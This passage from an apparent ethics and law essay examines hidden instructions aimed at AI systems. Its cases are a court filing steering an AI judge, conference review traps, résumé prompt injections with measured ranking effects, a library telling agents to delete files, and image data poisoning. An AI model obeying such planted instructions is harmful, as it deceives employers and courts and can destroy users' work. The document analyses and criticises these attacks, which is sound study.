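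Elliott called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems. Masnick and Moody recount in *Prompt injection stories* that the judge had issued some orders consisting of the single word "denied", and that Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reading the filings. One can sympathise, since a person who has no lawyer and gets one-word answers may well wonder whether a human or a machine is responding.

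In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that the instruction could have had only two outcomes: either the court used no AI and nobody would discover the text, or an AI came across it and the audit had succeeded. This leaves out the outcome that mattered most to the other side, in which an AI followed the instruction, nobody noticed, and Elliott won the motion. Lin found the same problem with the preprints. An audit is poorly designed if the auditor benefits when it goes undetected. A neutral question would have tested the court just as well, and a letter asking whether it used AI might have too.

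The judge, Walter Spader, decided the motion from a printed copy, so the hidden text had no effect on him. Kumar and Kumar (2026) explain in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* that he imposed a penalty anyway because he considered the attempt wrong whether or not it succeeded. He compared it to contacting a judge in secret, which is improper because the other party gets no chance to answer. Connecticut's new rules on AI in court filings covered errors in AI output and did not mention hidden instructions, but Spader held that everyone who comes before a court already owes it good faith.

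His reasoning shows why a court is a worse place than most for such an experiment. A lawsuit depends on each side hearing what the other tells the judge. The company Elliott was suing was entitled to read every argument against it, whether or not it had behaved badly. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned a year earlier that the adversarial system would be in trouble if one party could give a court's AI guidance that the judge never sees.

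Spader's penalty was fairly mild. Elliott must now file documents on paper, but the case continues, and people without lawyers may still use AI to help them write. Spader indicated that a first offence might have passed without much consequence, but Elliott hid more messages after a warning, this time as jokes. In a Brazilian case from the same year, two lawyers tried something similar at a labour court that does use AI to process filings. The court's system blocked the attempt, and the lawyers faced a fine and a referral to the disciplinary authorities. It seems right that they fared worse, because they knew the rules of their profession and were targeting an AI system that the court used.

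### Comparing the cases

| Case | Aim | Prior notice | Authority over the setting | Can the effects be undone? | Who pays if it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for praise in papers | Steer a decision | None | None | Seldom, once the conference has chosen its papers | Competing authors and readers |
| Conference traps | Reveal AI use | Rule announced; ICML's trap became widely known, NeurIPS kept details secret | Yes | Partly, since authors can submit elsewhere | Reviewers who broke the rule, but also co-authors and wrongly suspected authors |
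| NetworkManager and systemd | Reveal unreviewed or AI-written work | Yes, in a public file | Yes | Yes, the contributor can resubmit | The contributor, slightly |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | Stop agents from using the library | Partial at best | Over the library, not over users' own code | Only if the user kept copies | Programmers who use the library |
| Court filing | Steer a decision | None | None | Perhaps on appeal, if someone notices | The opposing party |

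The aim behind a hidden instruction distinguishes these cases better than anything else, but it isn't enough by itself. Link wasn't trying to gain anything from his users, but he still put their work at risk. NeurIPS only wanted to detect a breach of its rules, but its hidden instruction nearly led Auer to deny an innocent author a fair review.

Authority to set a trap matters partly because an author can use even a neutral trap selectively. Suppose an author puts one in a paper, of the kind Lin would accept as genuine. If a hostile review contains the trap's mark, the author can show it to the organisers and have the review thrown out, but the author has every reason to say nothing about a favourable review with the same mark. The trap is honest in design but becomes a way to steer the decision. Organisers can misuse a trap too, but they have less interest in which paper wins, and at ICML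 they applied one rule to everybody who had made the same promise.

Prior notice lets people change their behaviour before a hidden instruction affects them, but it doesn't make a harmful instruction harmless. Notice is valuable to a reviewer deciding whether to keep a promise, but nearly useless to a programmer whose computer installs updates overnight. It also has to reach the right people. NeurIPS had told its reviewers not to upload papers, but the people who most needed to know about the traps were honest reviewers who might come across one.

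Reversibility matters more when the reader of an instruction is a machine that can act. Someone who writes an instruction for an AI doesn't know which AI will read it, what that AI can do, or whether anybody is watching. An instruction to add a mark will do little damage even if an AI follows it to the letter, but an instruction to delete things may do a great deal. It would be sensible to judge a hidden instruction by what would happen if the most obedient AI with the least attentive user followed it, since its author can't rule that out.

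The question is harder when an institution judges people and will not tell them whether it uses AI to do so. Authors, litigants and job applicants have no authority over how they are judged, but they have some claim to know whether an AI is involved. Hiding an instruction in what they submit is easier to justify if they have asked first and got no answer. The instruction should be neutral, producing only a sign that an AI read it, and they should be ready to report that sign even if the decision went their way. An author could meet the last condition by telling the conference chairs about the instruction when submitting the paper. The hidden text in the 18 preprints and in Elliott's motion did not meet even the condition of neutrality, because it was written to get a favourable result from the AI.

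## Is it fair to hide text for an AI in a résumé?

Job applicants who hide text in their résumés are doing much the same as researchers who hid requests for praise in their papers. Both want a favourable decision, and both are competing for a limited number of places. But applicants often have a better excuse, because they need the work and may not know whether a person read their résumé.

### What applicants hide

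*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* covers 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company. The researchers' detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some, but their own checks make that less certain. About one in seven flags was false, set off by things like decorative lettering or leftover watermarks, and the researchers found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that had passed both of their detection methods. The true share could be slightly below 1%, but it could also be well above it because 100 résumés is a small sample for something so rare.

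In the study's two datasets, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged résumés contained hidden content but no command. Applicants most often hid a list of skills, but some hid work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. These figures imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command to an AI. Hidden content also appeared in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. Much of the hidden text that now seems aimed at AI therefore continues an older practice of tricking keyword-matching software.

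In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's announcement of the study, Kingery (2026) reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share of all résumés fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0% over the same period, so the number rose because there were more applications, not because applicants became more likely to hide text.

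Companies give different estimates of how common hidden text is. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1%, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times report from October 2025. The companies may be counting different things.

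Some applicants may not know that their résumés contain hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, pointed out that they may have used templates that already included it. A recruiter who automatically rejects every flagged résumé will punish those people, as well as anyone whose decorative lettering caused a false alarm.

### Does it work?

The researchers chose not to test whether the hidden text changed anyone's result, because experimenting on live hiring systems could have harmed applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues used invented résumés instead. They had two language models rank ten applicants for an IT support job, then added either a sentence of praise or an instruction to favour the applicant. Neither addition mentioned a new qualification.

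When all ten applicants had the same experience and only one résumé contained praise, the more susceptible model moved that applicant up by 4.2 places on average. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, since applicants already near the top have little room to rise. Praise had little effect on the other model, but the instruction moved the applicant up by 2.4 places. The benefit shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with the more susceptible model it was close to zero once about 80% of them did.

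Baxi and colleagues also tested a mixed group of ten applicants, half with ten years' experience and half with five. They report that added text could "occasionally" lift a weaker applicant above a stronger one. "Occasionally" seems too mild for the worst case they measured, in which an instruction raised a weaker applicant by 6.5 places on average. If the five weaker applicants start below the five stronger ones, their average position is eighth, so a rise of 6.5 places takes one of them past nearly everybody.

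These results show what can happen, but not how often. The experiment covered one job and ten résumés in an identical format. It also didn't test hidden lists of skills, which real applicants use far more than hidden praise or commands. Employers can also protect themselves. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that controls on whose instructions the software should follow reduced how often it obeyed instructions in résumés from about 96% to below 6%.

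In the best-known success story, a graduate told the New York Times that she had applied for about 60 psychology jobs and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs and got six interviews. The increase is striking, but the jobs and the time of year were different, and one person's luck can vary a great deal. Tom Oliver, who got the idea from TikTok, did not get the job described in The Star's report. A consultant named Fame Razak was invited to five interviews but lost at least one opportunity when a recruiter found the text.

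### What one applicant gains, the others lose

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 interviews, so each has a 10% chance. If one of them hides text that guarantees her an interview, her chance rises by 90 percentage points. The other 99 now compete for nine interviews, so each one's chance falls to about 9.1%, a loss of about 0.91 points. Together they lose 90 points, exactly what she gained, because the hidden text creates no new interviews.

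The result changes as more applicants hide text. The table is based on the assumptions that hidden text always beats an honest résumé and that chance decides between applicants who do the same thing.

| Applicants who hide text | Chance for each of them | Chance for each honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

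If every applicant hides text, nobody gains and their effort is wasted. Long before that point, honest applicants have no chance, so even people who dislike the trick have a reason to copy it. At the rate in the hireEZ data, about one résumé in a group of 100 would contain hidden text. The trick helps its user most, and is hardest for anyone else to notice, when it is this rare.

The hidden text lowers every other applicant's chance of an interview by only 0.91 percentage points, but nine times out of ten, the woman who hid it takes a whole interview that somebody else would have had. That person will never find out why they missed out. If the trick is less reliable and raises her chance only to 40%, she displaces someone less often, but her gain still comes entirely from the others, whose chances fall to 9.7%.

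Real applicants are seldom equally good, which usually makes hiding text worse. When it lets a weaker applicant displace a stronger one, the employer also loses, and the displaced applicant had a claim to the interview based on merit rather than just luck.

### The applicants' case

Razak defended his hidden text by pointing to what recruiters do: "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Employers did automate first. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites surveys suggesting that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring. According to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. "You just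 need that first chance," said Oliver, who thought no person would read his application unless he got past the software.

These complaints are reasonable. Someone who spends an evening on an application and receives an automatic rejection has been treated with less care than they showed. But Razak's comparison supports less than he wants it to. If employers may use AI to read résumés, applicants may use AI to write them, and many recruiters agree. Jana Procházková, who runs human resources at a Czech software company, encourages applicants to use AI this way, but says in Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026) that "trying to game the screening software is something different". The difference is that the applicant hides something from the person who will rely on the result, which an employer who discloses its AI screening does not do.

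Recruiters disagree about hidden text. Natalie Park, who recruits for an e-commerce company, rejects applicants when she finds it because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Louis Taylor, the British recruiter who found Oliver's hidden text, phoned him about it and says some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius. Phoning seems the better response, because it gives someone who used a bad template a chance to explain.

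Razak's argument is addressed only to recruiters, not to the other applicants, who automated nothing and may have received just as many unexplained rejections as he did.

### How well does the software judge?

Applicants would have little to complain about if screening software were accurate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. Most models chose the more qualified applicant over 95% of the time when the difference was three qualifications. When it was only one, OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and the weakest model in about half.

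In most of these errors, the model failed to choose between the applicants. GPT-5 picked the worse applicant in fewer than 1% of pairs, according to the researchers' figures. That is reassuring only if a person reviews the undecided cases, and many employers set their software to rank applicants regardless. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used real résumés from Reddit. Stronger models have since appeared, but an employer with thousands of applications may well choose a cheaper one.

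Cheaper models can be very sensitive to how a résumé is presented. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote résumés without changing the qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or polishing the prose with AI. Small, freely available models then changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of their decisions about which of two applicants was better. Some of those changes will have corrected an earlier mistake, but an applicant's prospects should not depend on whether their résumé uses bullet points.

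Larger models have similar problems. Roy and colleagues tested four and found that all were more likely to choose the stronger of two applicants when that person's résumé came second. When it came first, two of the models chose that applicant less than half the time. The models detected a missing required qualification 26% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.

The evidence on discrimination is more mixed. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models tended to pick white men least often, the reverse of what some earlier studies had found. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name overall. Individual scores could still differ sharply. One model gave the same résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. Human screeners are not a safe standard of comparison either, since studies in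 the United States and India have found that they discriminate by name.

This research gives applicants stronger grounds to call the software arbitrary than to call it consistently prejudiced. Arbitrary selection isn't always unfair, since a lottery between equals would still give each of the 100 applicants a 10% chance. The unfairness becomes serious if many employers use the same software, because a person it misjudges may be rejected every time, whereas a lottery would give them a new chance with each application.

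Hidden text corrects none of this. The software's main fault is that it responds to things irrelevant to the job, and someone who hides a command exploits that fault.

### Hidden lies, hidden truths and open rewording

Suppose a warehouse worker is applying for a job that requires a forklift certificate. He might hide text in his résumé claiming a certificate he doesn't have. If he does have one, he might hide text that says so, or he might change "licensed for lift trucks" to "forklift certificate" in plain view because the advertisement uses that phrase.

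The hidden lie is plainly wrong, whatever the law on fraud says. The employer may put an untrained man in charge of a dangerous vehicle, and an applicant who trained for the certificate may lose the job to him. Hiding the lie makes it worse, because a recruiter can't question him about a claim she can't see.

If the hidden text is true, the applicant misleads nobody about what he can do. But he gives the software and the recruiter different documents, so the recruiter may not know why the software recommended him. That is a much smaller wrong, but it is odd that he would need to do it, since he could have written the fact where everyone would see it. People who hide long lists of skills or copies of the employer's requirements presumably do so because a recruiter who saw them would not be impressed.

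A hidden command or line of praise is harder to classify because it may contain no claim about the applicant's qualifications. It is morally closer to lying, since the applicant is trying to get an interview without giving the employer any reason to offer one.

Open rewording can also push other applicants down the ranking. If the new phrase moves the warehouse worker up, somebody else moves down, just as with hidden text. So harm to rivals cannot be what makes hidden text unfair, or it would be unfair to write a good résumé. Rewording is acceptable because the recruiter can see and check what he wrote, and because every other applicant can reword their résumé too without spoiling the ranking for the employer. Bok asked whether people could defend their reasons publicly. The worker could easily defend the change of phrase to the other applicants, but he would have trouble defending a hidden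 command.

One objection is that rewording favours people who can pay for coaching or know which phrases employers use. It does, and Chen and Xiao's results suggest that presentation may matter far more than it should. But they measured only whether decisions changed, not which style works best, so an applicant can't be sure that rewording will help. Coaching also gave applicants an advantage before AI, and hidden text would not remove it. The first people to learn about hidden text are unlikely to be the least advantaged. In the hireEZ data, applicants for senior executive posts used it at above-average rates, as did people at the start of their careers.

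### Does a faulty filter excuse the trick?

The case for hidden text is strongest when the software has made a specific mistake about the applicant. Suppose Anna, a payroll clerk, spent two years out of work with cancer, and the software marks her down for the gap. The people suing Workday make a similar allegation, that its software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss that claim. Workday denies it and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

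Anna is as good as the other 99 applicants, so her chance should be 10%, but the software has mistakenly cut it to 2%. The missing eight points have gone to her rivals, who now have about 10.08% each. If hidden text restored her chance to exactly 10%, each rival would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, and only what the mistake had given them, so they seem to have no grounds for complaint.

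This argument is sound as far as it goes, but hidden text is not that precise. When it worked best in the experiments by Baxi and colleagues, it moved applicants close to the top rather than back to where they belonged. If it takes Anna from 2% to 100%, about 8 of the 98 points she gains were rightly hers, and the other 90 come from applicants who did nothing to her. One of them may also have been ill, and if that person has the same gap and an honest résumé, they are disadvantaged first by the filter and then by Anna's hidden text.

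Anna is also unlikely to know that the software made a mistake, because a rejection looks the same whether the software misjudged her or ten other people were better. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the people suing it describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on the disputed features as from 112 that had. The court has not ruled on this argument, but if it is right, some applicants are blaming AI for decisions made without it. Almost any rejected applicant can believe that the filter was at fault, so an excuse that depends on that belief would cover nearly everybody.

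If the employer bought the software without testing it, Anna may owe the employer very little. But as with the benefits agency, the employer's carelessness doesn't weaken her rivals' complaints against her.

### Are there better options?

Necessity requires Anna to consider less harmful ways of getting a fair hearing. She could ask for a person to review her application. This takes nothing from her rivals that they were entitled to, since a person who reviews it properly will rank her where she belongs. Whether it works depends on the employer. Kingery says that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, but that helps Anna only if they look at the applicants the software ranked low. People may also defer to the software. Roy and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

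Anna could complain to a regulator. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each breach of its law on automated hiring tools (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A fine might persuade the employer to fix its software, but it would not get her an interview, and she would first have to find out that the employer had used AI. Experts quoted by Claims Journal think so few applicants have sued partly because they don't know AI was used, and partly because it is hard to bring a case about such new technology.

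Mobley's lawsuit shows how long the courts can take. He sued in 2023. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to split up the group, arguing that for most of them there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored or ranked them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Few applicants could produce that evidence on their own, because they don't see what happens to a résumé after they send it.

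None of these routes is likely to help Anna before her savings run out. She can explain the gap openly, describe her skills in the employer's words and look for employers who read applications by hand, but a badly designed filter may still reject her. If it does, she arguably meets the necessity condition, since no gentler method would have got her this interview.

Proportionality still counts against her, because the applicants who lose an interview to her are bystanders who need one as much as she does. Hidden text also leaves the filter in place for the next person with a gap in their résumé, because the employer sees a successful applicant and has no reason to suspect that its software penalises people who have been ill. A complaint or a lawsuit is slow and may fail, but if it succeeds, it helps that next person too.

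## What does the law say, and how much does that settle?

Whether an act is legal does not settle whether it is wrong. The laws most likely to apply to people who trick AI systems are those on computer misuse, fraud and contract. Legislators wrote the main statutes well before today's image generators and chatbots existed, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. The outcome of a real case would also depend on details that a comparison of principles leaves out, so such a comparison is not legal advice.

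### Your own picture and somebody else's computer

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes two hypothetical people who mislead a machine by changing what it sees. The founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant, and one of the rival's cars misses a sign and crashes. A shoplifter stealing groceries wears make-up that causes the shop's facial recognition to identify her as someone else. The founder had no right to deface the signs, but the shoplifter may wear any make-up she likes, even though the theft is illegal.

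That difference matters morally, but Calo and colleagues doubt it would matter much under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking. If a court decided that defacing the stop sign broke the Act, a prosecutor could argue that wearing make-up to avoid the government's cameras at an airport broke it too. The man who planted poisonous mushrooms owned the garden, so ownership is not a complete moral guide either.

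It also matters who puts the altered material on the computer. An illustrator who posts a cloaked picture on her own site doesn't send it to a developer. The developer's scraper copies it. Someone who uploads false data to a company's system, or publishes software that runs on other people's machines, is much more clearly interfering with someone else's computer.

### Computer misuse in the United States

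The Act (full text on govinfo) makes it a crime to knowingly cause "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, and damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. A first offence can carry up to ten years in prison if, for example, it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year or threatens public health.

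Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, think data poisoning could plausibly break this law. In one experiment they discuss, poisoned health data changed the recommended doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. If someone did this to a real system, prosecutors could argue that the poisoned examples counted as code and the worse model as damage. The researchers are less sure about systems that learn from whatever the public gives them, because it is hard to say when an input becomes malicious or when such a model counts as damaged.

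Calo and colleagues give a hypothetical example of this difficulty. A lender invites internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders marked as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers have arguably planted a flaw in the lender's model, but they have also done what the website invited them to do. In a real case, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out, and the court refused to treat this as hacking.

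The Act is harder to apply to a cloaked picture on the artist's own site. A prosecutor would have to show that the artist caused the transmission, although the company's own program fetched the picture, and that she intended damage, when she only wanted the model to fail at copying her style. Intent would be easier to prove against someone who used Nightshade to corrupt a model, but the prosecutor would still have to show that this person caused the transmission. A developer that had ignored the artist's refusal would also make an awkward witness, because she had only put the picture on her own site.

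Tarpits raise a similar question because courts have applied the Act to people who sent thousands of emails to overwhelm somebody's system. But a tarpit only answers requests, and a crawler's operator can stop sending them.

Destructive instructions are easier to bring under the Act. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), as summarised by Justia, an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who sabotaged his employer's systems. It held that the law forbids intentional damage when the person had no permission to do that particular damage. Suppose a programmer installs a library that contains an instruction for AI agents to delete files, as jqwik 1.10.0 did, and an agent follows it. The programmer agreed to run the library but not to lose any work, so the fact that the programmer installed it would be a weak defence for the maintainer. The prosecution would still have to prove that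 the maintainer intended and caused the damage, even though the agent deleted the files.

### Computer misuse in the United Kingdom

Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers any "unauthorised act in relation to a computer" by a person who knows it is unauthorised and intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about such effects is also enough, so a maintainer who published an order to delete files might be guilty even if he meant it only as an insult. The intent need not relate to any particular computer, so someone who poisons training data couldn't escape liability by saying she didn't know whose model would learn from it. The maximum sentence is ten years.

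According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, data becomes unreliable if a computer records it as coming from one person when it came from another. A scraped copy of a cloaked picture records exactly what the artist posted, so it is not unreliable in this sense. To be guilty, the artist must also have known that her act was unauthorised, and she has a good answer to that if she sincerely believed she could alter her own pictures.

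How courts interpret section 3 also matters to the makers of poisoning tools, because under section 3A anyone who supplies a tool believing it is likely to be used to commit a section 3 offence can go to prison for up to two years. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the tool solely for crime and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. In deciding whether any prosecution is in the public interest, prosecutors should also consider the damage done, whether the main motive was money, and whether the suspect used sophisticated means to hide their identity. An artist who openly poisons her own pictures would do better on these factors than the anonymous operator of Poison Fountain.

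### What courts have left open

In 2018, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, judges had "not had much cause" to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. Courts still appear not to have tested whether the American or the British Act covers a cloaked or poisoned picture on its owner's site. The penalties in Connecticut and Brazil were for hidden instructions in documents filed in court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* recounts the Brazilian case, in which a court fined two lawyers. Judges have long had authority over what litigants tell them, so we can learn little from those cases about pictures on a website.

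Companies can try to fill the gaps with contracts. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that some American courts had treated a breach of a website's terms as "exceeding authorized access", which made it hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That argument is weaker since the Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly in Van Buren v. United States in 2021. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, says the dispute was about "a core definition at the heart" of the Act.

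A company can still sue for breach of contract, but it can sue only someone who agreed to the contract. An illustrator who has never opened an account with a developer has promised it nothing, but a job applicant who ticked a box declaring that a form was accurate has made a promise to the employer.

### Lying to software in a job application

Fraud law traditionally concerned lies that people believed, so it was hard to apply to lies told to machines. The UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, avoids this problem. Someone commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if someone submits it to a system or device meant to handle communications, even if no person is involved, so a court doesn't have to decide whether software can believe anything.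 The Act's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip and PIN machine, and explain that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software received it.

The warehouse worker discussed earlier hides a false claim to a forklift certificate where only software will read it. He knows the claim is untrue, submits it to a system that receives applications, and hopes to earn wages as a result. If a court found that he acted dishonestly, he would probably be guilty of fraud even if he never got an interview, because fraud does not require him to actually gain anything.

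If he has the certificate, the hidden claim is true, and section 2 is unlikely to apply. A hidden command to rank him first is a harder case. It states no fact, but the Act also covers implied representations, so a prosecutor might argue that anyone who submits a résumé implies that the recruiter can see everything in it.

Germany has a separate offence for computer fraud. In juris's English translation of the criminal code, ordinary fraud under section 263 requires the offender to cause or maintain an error, which is hard to attribute to a computer. Section 263a instead covers people who influence the result of data processing, for example by using "incorrect or incomplete data". They must intend to obtain an unlawful financial benefit and must damage someone else's property. The maximum sentence is normally five years, or ten in especially serious cases.

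The warehouse worker's false claim is plainly incorrect data, but an interview alone costs the employer very little. A German prosecutor would have to show that the false ranking led to a financial loss, or at least that the worker was trying to cause one. If a recruiter then hired him, wrongly believing he was qualified, ordinary fraud might be the better charge, because a person would have made the error.

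The German offence may be broader than the British one in another way, because it also covers "other unauthorised influence" on data processing, which could include a hidden command that states nothing false. British law, however, is stricter about lies that achieve nothing. Both laws protect the people who stand to lose by the deception, and neither treats the software as a victim.

### What the EU requires of developers

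The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter how they work, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, places this duty on "providers", the Act's term for those who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market. Article 15 does not make poisoning a crime or impose any duty on artists.

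High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits, but usually not ordinary image generators. Article 15 is therefore more relevant to hidden text in résumés than to Nightshade. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines Article 55, which covers the security of general-purpose models.

Developers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Job applicants could therefore be screened by exempt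 software for years after the rule takes effect.

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which might eventually help someone like Anna, whom the software marked down for a gap in employment. The American computer-misuse law gives her no similar protection, and it expressly bars people from using it to sue over negligently designed software.

### A law against hiding from cameras

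Some laws directly forbid people to evade recognition. Since 1 October 2025, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) has made it a misdemeanour, rather than a traffic infraction, to knowingly attach anything to or around a number plate that interferes with its "detectability" or with "the ability to record" its details. Buying or possessing a device for obscuring plates is also a misdemeanour, selling one is a more serious misdemeanour, and using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it is a felony.

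Florida's law doesn't mention automated plate readers, but it covers plates that a person can read and a camera cannot. It makes no exception for drivers who object to surveillance. *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), published by Ban the Cams, a campaign against such cameras, criticises the law for that reason.

A number plate differs from a face because the state issues it so that others can identify the car. The victim of a hit-and-run may need to read it. A driver agrees to display her plate in return for using public roads, but a pedestrian who paints her face has made no such agreement. The Florida law does not apply to her or to the shirts covered in false number plates, because neither involves attaching anything to a car's plate.

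### Reasons to obey a law you think mistaken

Suppose a Florida driver thinks plate readers are unjust because they record the trips of people who have done nothing wrong. She still has good reasons to leave her plate uncovered. She may be mistaken about the cameras, and other citizens who have thought about them just as carefully disagree with her. A democratic law lets people who disagree settle on a common rule, and if she exempts herself, she gives her own opinion more weight than theirs.

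Fairness gives her another reason to obey the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow a rule owe them the same restraint. She benefits when other drivers keep their plates readable, for example if one of them hits her car and speeds off. She can obey the law and still challenge it by voting, going to court or joining a campaign like Ban the Cams.

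These reasons are weaker for people who have no say in the law and no remedy under it. Siva Kumar and colleagues think that dissidents in a totalitarian state should be able to evade facial recognition with specially made glasses, and those dissidents never had a vote whose outcome they ought to respect. An illustrator in Kenya is in a similar but less extreme position if American companies train on her pictures. She cannot vote for the legislators who decide what those companies may copy, and she probably can't afford to sue in California. Hart's argument is also weaker for her, because if scrapers ignore her refusals, she gets little restraint in return for her own.

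But some legal remedies are better than others. An American illustrator whose lawsuit is slow and expensive has more to lose by giving up on the law than someone with no access to a court, and her case may establish a rule that protects other artists. People without a remedy still have reason to obey a law that prevents harm to others. The warehouse worker may have no way to reach a human recruiter, but the law against his false claim also protects the colleagues who will work near his forklift.

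Computer-misuse laws are a difficult case because they protect a reckless scraper's systems as well as a hospital's. An illustrator with no legal remedy against a scraper has a much better excuse for breaking such a law if her act could harm only the scraper than if it might also affect a hospital.

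## Should developers treat resistance as an attack, as feedback, or as both?

Developers can respond in several ways when people trick their systems. A company that finds poisoned pictures in its training data can delete them, sue the artist, change how it collects pictures, or try to find out why artists are angry. Its choice depends partly on whether it sees the artist as an attacker or as someone with a complaint.

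### The case for calling it an attack

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the makers of three image generators for their side of the dispute with artists, and only OpenAI replied. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports that a spokesperson would not discuss data poisoning directly but said the company kept trying to make its products "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, a site for game and digital artists, took the remark as a sign that Glaze and Nightshade work, but that doesn't follow, since companies also prepare for attacks that have never succeeded.

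"Abuse" is a harsh word for what an artist does to her own picture, but OpenAI has good reason to want protection against it. Many of its users had no part in the scraping and can't check the model's answers. A developer owes its users a system that works, even if the developer wronged the artists whose pictures it took.

A filter also can't detect motives. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. This is a significant concession because they are critics of such systems. If a developer left a weakness in place for protesters, robbers could use it too.

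Security specialists therefore classify attacks without considering the attacker's motive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's knowledge and abilities, and the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. These properties include availability, which means that other people can get reliable service, and integrity, which means that the system does what its owner intended. An applicant who hides a command in a résumé violates integrity, and so does a swindler who hides one on a web page to make a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product. Vassilev and colleagues add that the victim of a hidden instruction is often the person using the model.

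This is a sensible way to organise a guide for engineers, because someone fixing a vulnerability needs to know how people exploit it, not why. But the guide leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. It has a category for what Anna, the payroll clerk, does if she hides text in her résumé, but none for what the software did when it marked her down for having had cancer. An employer that consulted only its security staff would learn that applicants hide text, but not that the software penalises people who have had cancer.

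Later, the guide discusses what to do about people who attack a model they are using. One suggestion is to ban them "if their intentions appear malicious". So the specialists consider motive when they decide how to treat the person, but not when they decide what to block.

### Whom does a defence protect?

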